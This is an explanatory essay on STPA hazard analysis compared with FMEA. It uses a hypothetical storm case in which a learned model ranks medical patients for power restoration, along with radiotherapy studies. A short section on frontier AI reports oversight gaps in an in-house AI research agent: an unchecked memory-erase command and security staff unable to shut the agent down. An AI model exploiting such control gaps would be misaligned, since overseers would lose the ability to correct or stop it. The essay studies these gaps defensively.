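The hazard is that a patient's home has no power and no crew is due before the battery runs out. Reversing it gives the constraint that every patient's home without power must have a crew due before then. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for advanced AI in the same way. One of its hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do, so the constraint is that they must match "at all times". A safeguard approved for one version can break that constraint on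 the day the next version arrives, as the threshold of 80 did.

Separating the hazard from the loss is useful because there is often time to act between them. Before a major outage at Google in 2021, according to a summary on besthub.dev, incorrect usage data led an automatic program to cut a service's computing resources far below what the service needed. The cut did not take effect for weeks, so engineers could have reversed it in time. The summary doesn't mention a learned model.

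The second stage models the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what feedback each party gets. The power company's managers set the procedure and the threshold, dispatchers send crews, and crews restore the power. Feedback comes from the crews' reports and the outage map. The firm's engineers control the model, but they get only test scores and never hear which patients went without power. The health authority controls the list and gets no feedback from the storm.

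In the third stage, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe because it is missing or wrong, happens at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher sends a crew | The patient's home gets no crew | The crew goes to the patient's old address | The crew arrives after the battery has run out | The crew leaves before the supply is stable |
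| Dispatcher corrects an address | The new address stays on a notepad | The correction goes to the wrong Thomas Reed | The correction comes after the crew has left | The correction lasts only until the next refresh |
| Firm changes the model | A known fault stays in use | The new scores do not fit the threshold | The change comes before the power company has tested it | A trial version stays in use after the trial |
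| Duty manager opens the telephone line | Households can't report that a crew has missed them | The line takes dispatchers away from a sound ranking | The line opens after batteries have run out | The line closes while households are still waiting |

At this stage the analyst includes entries regardless of how likely they are or whether a safeguard already exists. Leaving one out because "somebody would notice" would hide that assumption.

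The fourth stage is to work out why a sensible person or a working program would do any of these things. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) suggests looking for missing or late feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions.

### Two failure paths without a broken part

Suppose a patient who has moved calls the power company at 11:00. A dispatcher types the new address into the dispatch software and tells the patient that a crew is coming. At noon the dispatchers' cache refreshes from the company's copy of the medical list, as it does every six hours, and overwrites the new address with the old one. At 12:40 a crew finishes a job, takes the next address from the screen and reconnects an empty house.

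The dispatcher acted correctly, and the cache refreshed on time from an exact copy of the latest list. The phone call may even have made matters worse, because a patient who expects a crew is less likely to go to a neighbour with a generator. On this path, the correction did not last long enough and had no route back to the health authority. A correction must therefore stay in force until the health authority's list includes it.

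The other path starts with version 5 of the model, which puts only 12 of the 40 urgent homes above the old threshold. Suppose the duty manager opens the telephone line only if no valid ranking arrives within ten minutes. The ranking arrives on time and in the right format, so the line stays closed. Crews reach all 12 homes, and the manager's screen shows that every priority home has power. The other 28 households can't report that they are still waiting, because nobody is answering the line.

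The model ranked the homes in the right order, the manager followed the rule, and the telephone line would have worked. To prevent this failure, the power company could open the line in every storm. The manager's screen could also show the number of listed patients without power (40) beside the number of priority homes (12), so that the manager would be likely to notice the gap.

The more common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), might not find either path. An FMEA team lists the ways each step could fail, scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. An experienced team might still think of a correction that disappears, but listing faults in the cache, the model and the telephone line wouldn't help them find it, because none of the three is faulty.

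### Turning the map into tests

The power company can test each requirement from the analysis by inserting a fault. It should write down what counts as a pass before it runs each test, because afterwards it is easy to accept whatever happened.

| Test | What the testers do | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Add an invented patient whose address somebody last confirmed 13 months ago, but give the row today's date | Staff ring the tester before a crew gets the address, and the corrected address survives the next cache refresh and the next monthly list |
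| Duplicate name | Add two invented patients with the same name and street but different birth dates, then close one record | The program keeps them apart or asks a person to decide, and the other patient stays in the ranking |
| Unannounced version change | Install a model that gives the same order with lower scores, without telling the dispatchers | The software refuses to use the old threshold, or a dispatcher stops the ranking before approving it |
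| Missing fallback | Withhold the ranking and the telephone line together | The duty manager turns to the printed list within ten minutes, and a crew has its first address within half an hour |

The tests should run on a copy of the system, with a supervisor who can stop them and a test crew to receive the addresses. Afterwards somebody has to remove the invented patients from every copy of the list, or a real crew could set out for one of them in the next storm.

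The testers also need cases with nothing wrong, because dispatchers who rejected every ranking would pass the version test but leave everyone waiting. To pass, dispatchers should also have to get a crew on time to, say, 19 of 20 homes in these unaltered cases.

The testers should also record who caught the fault and at which handoff, then compare that handoff with the one where the map shows it should be caught. If a dispatcher notices the outdated address only because they are friends with the family, the age check has still failed. A fault that passes through a system missing from the map shows that the map is incomplete.

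### What analyses of working systems found

Some of the best evidence comes from radiotherapy. Ethos, a treatment machine, makes a new plan from a scan at each session. Its software uses AI to outline nearby organs, and an oncologist reviews the outlines (*CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*). Massachusetts General Hospital connected Ethos to another company's patient-record system. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to the combined system in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*.

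The team found 496 unsafe control actions. The hospital's existing checks would probably have detected 257 of these, so the team concentrated on the other 239. Most of the 496 arose from interactions between staff and software rather than from software failures. Distraction or forgetting made up 20.1% of the causes, rushing 17.2% and poor training 15.9%. Many problems involved copying information by hand between the companies' systems. For example, a therapist could forget to copy instructions for positioning the patient, or not know where to enter them.

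When Foote and colleagues wrote their report, the hospital had given more than 600 treatments and had seen no unsafe action that was missing from the list. This is encouraging, but the team kept revising the analysis during the first year of treatment, which weakens the result. The team changed procedures at the same time, so it could not measure whether the analysis reduced errors.

A hospital in Würzburg, Germany, ran a better test of prediction, although it used FMEA. Its staff listed 122 possible failures before they began treating patients with Ethos. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared that list with 126 irregularities that staff reported in the first year. Routine checks had caught most of them. Many of the irregularities matched the list, but some did not. For example, a few unintended clicks could fix an outline in place,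 so the software no longer recalculated it from the day's scan.

Handoffs and versions caused problems there too. Ethos did not automatically report each dose to the hospital's record system, so staff had to enter it by hand and failed to do so at least 27 times. Attempts to correct the record on the next treatment day created errors that were especially hard to detect. When staff imported a plan from other software, Ethos made a second version of it, and in five cases someone could have chosen the wrong plan. An outdated planning template was also among the five highest risks in the revised analysis.

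So FMEA can find failures at handoffs, at least after people have used the system for a year. But two of the six highest risks in the new ranking came from steps the hospital had added to reduce earlier risks, so a map needs to be reviewed after every fix.

Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, used STPA on a machine that follows a patient's movements during treatment. They do not describe its software as a learned model, so the study is evidence about automation in general. The analysis produced 595 possible causes of unsafe actions. The hospital's staff rated 440 of them uninteresting, often because existing practices already dealt with them, and the team pursued 61.

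| Analysis | Method | What it listed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | STPA | 119 control actions, 496 unsafe ones | An hour's meeting each month for a year, plus several hours per person in between |
| Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026 | STPA | 21 control actions, 108 unsafe ones, 595 causes | An estimated 200 to 250 hours for an experienced team |
| Wegener and colleagues | FMEA, revised after a year | 111 failure modes | About 100 hours, plus roughly as much preparation |

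If "several hours" means three, Foote and colleagues' seven-person team spent about 340 hours. The storm decision has fewer steps than a course of radiotherapy but more organisations to question, so a few hundred hours may be a reasonable guess for mapping it.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the methods directly. They trained 21 students to use STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Three groups of seven then analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. None of these systems involved a learned model.

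| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most safety requirements but took the longest, so it produced only about 10% more per minute than FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the shares in the second column by dividing each method's count by the total from all three, so the shares compare the lengths of the lists and don't measure how much of the real danger any method found. The experiment is modest support for STPA because it had only three lists per method, all from beginners.

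Counting hazards is also a poor way to compare methods, because an unsafe control action is a different unit from a failure mode. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 studies, of which three-quarters used FMEA and a tenth used STPA. One study from 2016 used both on the same kind of treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes. FMEA seems to have found more if its failure modes are compared with the unsafe control actions, but STPA seems to have found more if they are compared with the possible causes.

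*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports that several comparisons from other industries recommend using STPA alongside another method. Using both makes sense for the storm case, where an ordinary list of faults would cover a broken radio and STPA would cover the lost correction.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that standard STPA missed some hazards that an extended version found, because the extension also covers how developers build and train the learned model. The extension takes longer and is more complicated. For the storm map, it would add a branch for the training data, which might reveal that the data included few younger patients with breathing machines.

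### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. Mylius started from a published outline of an argument that this arrangement could be safe, and found both technical and organisational causes of failure that the outline had left out. For example, nothing checked that a command to erase the agent's memory had worked, and security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the agent down when managers wanted the research finished.

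These causes are plausible, and testing the model alone would probably miss the organisational ones. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is an easy test of the method. Mylius did not analyse a real deployment, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The paper recommends that AI companies run a small trial, record the hours it takes and compare the results with those of their current methods.

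The strongest claim about prevented harm in the paper comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers worked part time for five months, applying STPA to a service's reliability. Google reported that they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but Google evidently found the approach useful. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes its wider use in the company's production systems.

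### Different analysts draw different maps

Analysts who ask the same STPA questions can reach different results. The 2025 review by Hindmarsh and colleagues lists two earlier STPA studies of Ethos, which found 119 and 18 unsafe control actions, while Foote and colleagues found 496. The studies covered different hospitals and parts of the work, which accounts for some of the difference, but the counts also show how much depends on where the analyst draws the boundary and how finely they divide the steps.

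In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether analysts got consistent results when they repeated an analysis, and whether those results agreed with a reference. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) ranked STPA best of four methods against a benchmark. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA's ranking may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

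Combining several people's analyses seems to help. Dallat and Salmon tested a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* and found that individuals did poorly but their pooled analyses were much better. If each analyst independently found 45% of the risks, three together would find 83%, though in practice they would find fewer because colleagues often overlook the same things. The power company should therefore ask a dispatcher, a nurse from a clinic and an engineer from the firm to draw the map separately before they compare versions.

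### What companies won't show

An analyst can map only what other organisations disclose. Hindmarsh and colleagues treated the parts of the treatment machine that the manufacturer controlled as black boxes, recording what went in and came out. This was reasonable for a hospital that could not change those parts, but it leaves out any failure path that starts inside them. Afterwards, they planned to ask the manufacturer whether it would share more treatment data.

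In the storm case, the firm might refuse to disclose which language model reads the clinic notes. The map should then say "unknown" in that box, with the date and the name of the person who refused, because a blank would suggest that nobody had asked. The power company can still test the firm's output with invented clinic notes and ask for notice of any change.

### When the map itself goes out of date

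Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) note that there is no published guideline on how often to update an STPA. They suggest checking the control structure every year, then reviewing the causes and safeguards. That may suit a treatment machine with a stable workflow, but it is too slow for a map that includes versions. If the eight things that govern the storm decision each change about once a year at random times, a map has about a 51% chance of still being correct after one month.

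It would be better to update the map whenever something changes. The firm could be prevented from installing a new model until somebody at the power company has updated the model's row and checked the threshold. The software can also compare the versions in each decision record with those on the map and raise an alarm if they differ. That check would catch both unannounced changes and announced ones that nobody entered, provided the supplier gives each version its own identifier.

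### Fixes that add work

Finding many hazards can lead an organisation to add many checks. The 2025 review found that 62% of the studies recommended new or changed procedures and 54% recommended more checks, while very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error. Most of the fixes added to the staff's workload. Rushing was already the second most common cause in the Massachusetts study, so adding another checklist could lead to more errors.

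The power company could remove a handoff instead of giving M. Shah, who had 400 homes to approve, a longer form. For example, the dispatch software could read the health authority's current list directly. This would shorten the delay and let people make corrections in one place, but dispatchers would need a saved copy in case the connection failed.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

None of these studies measured how many accidents an analysis prevented, and measuring that would be very hard. Suppose a patient is seriously harmed in one storm out of ten, and a map halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 storms with a map and 435 without.

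Testing with inserted faults gives an answer much sooner. Several power companies could run the same four tests, choose at random which of them draw a map first, and repeat the tests with new faults six months later. If the companies with maps caught more faults without delaying more ordinary cases, that would be fairly good evidence that mapping helps. It would not show how often the faults that testers think to insert are the ones that hurt people.
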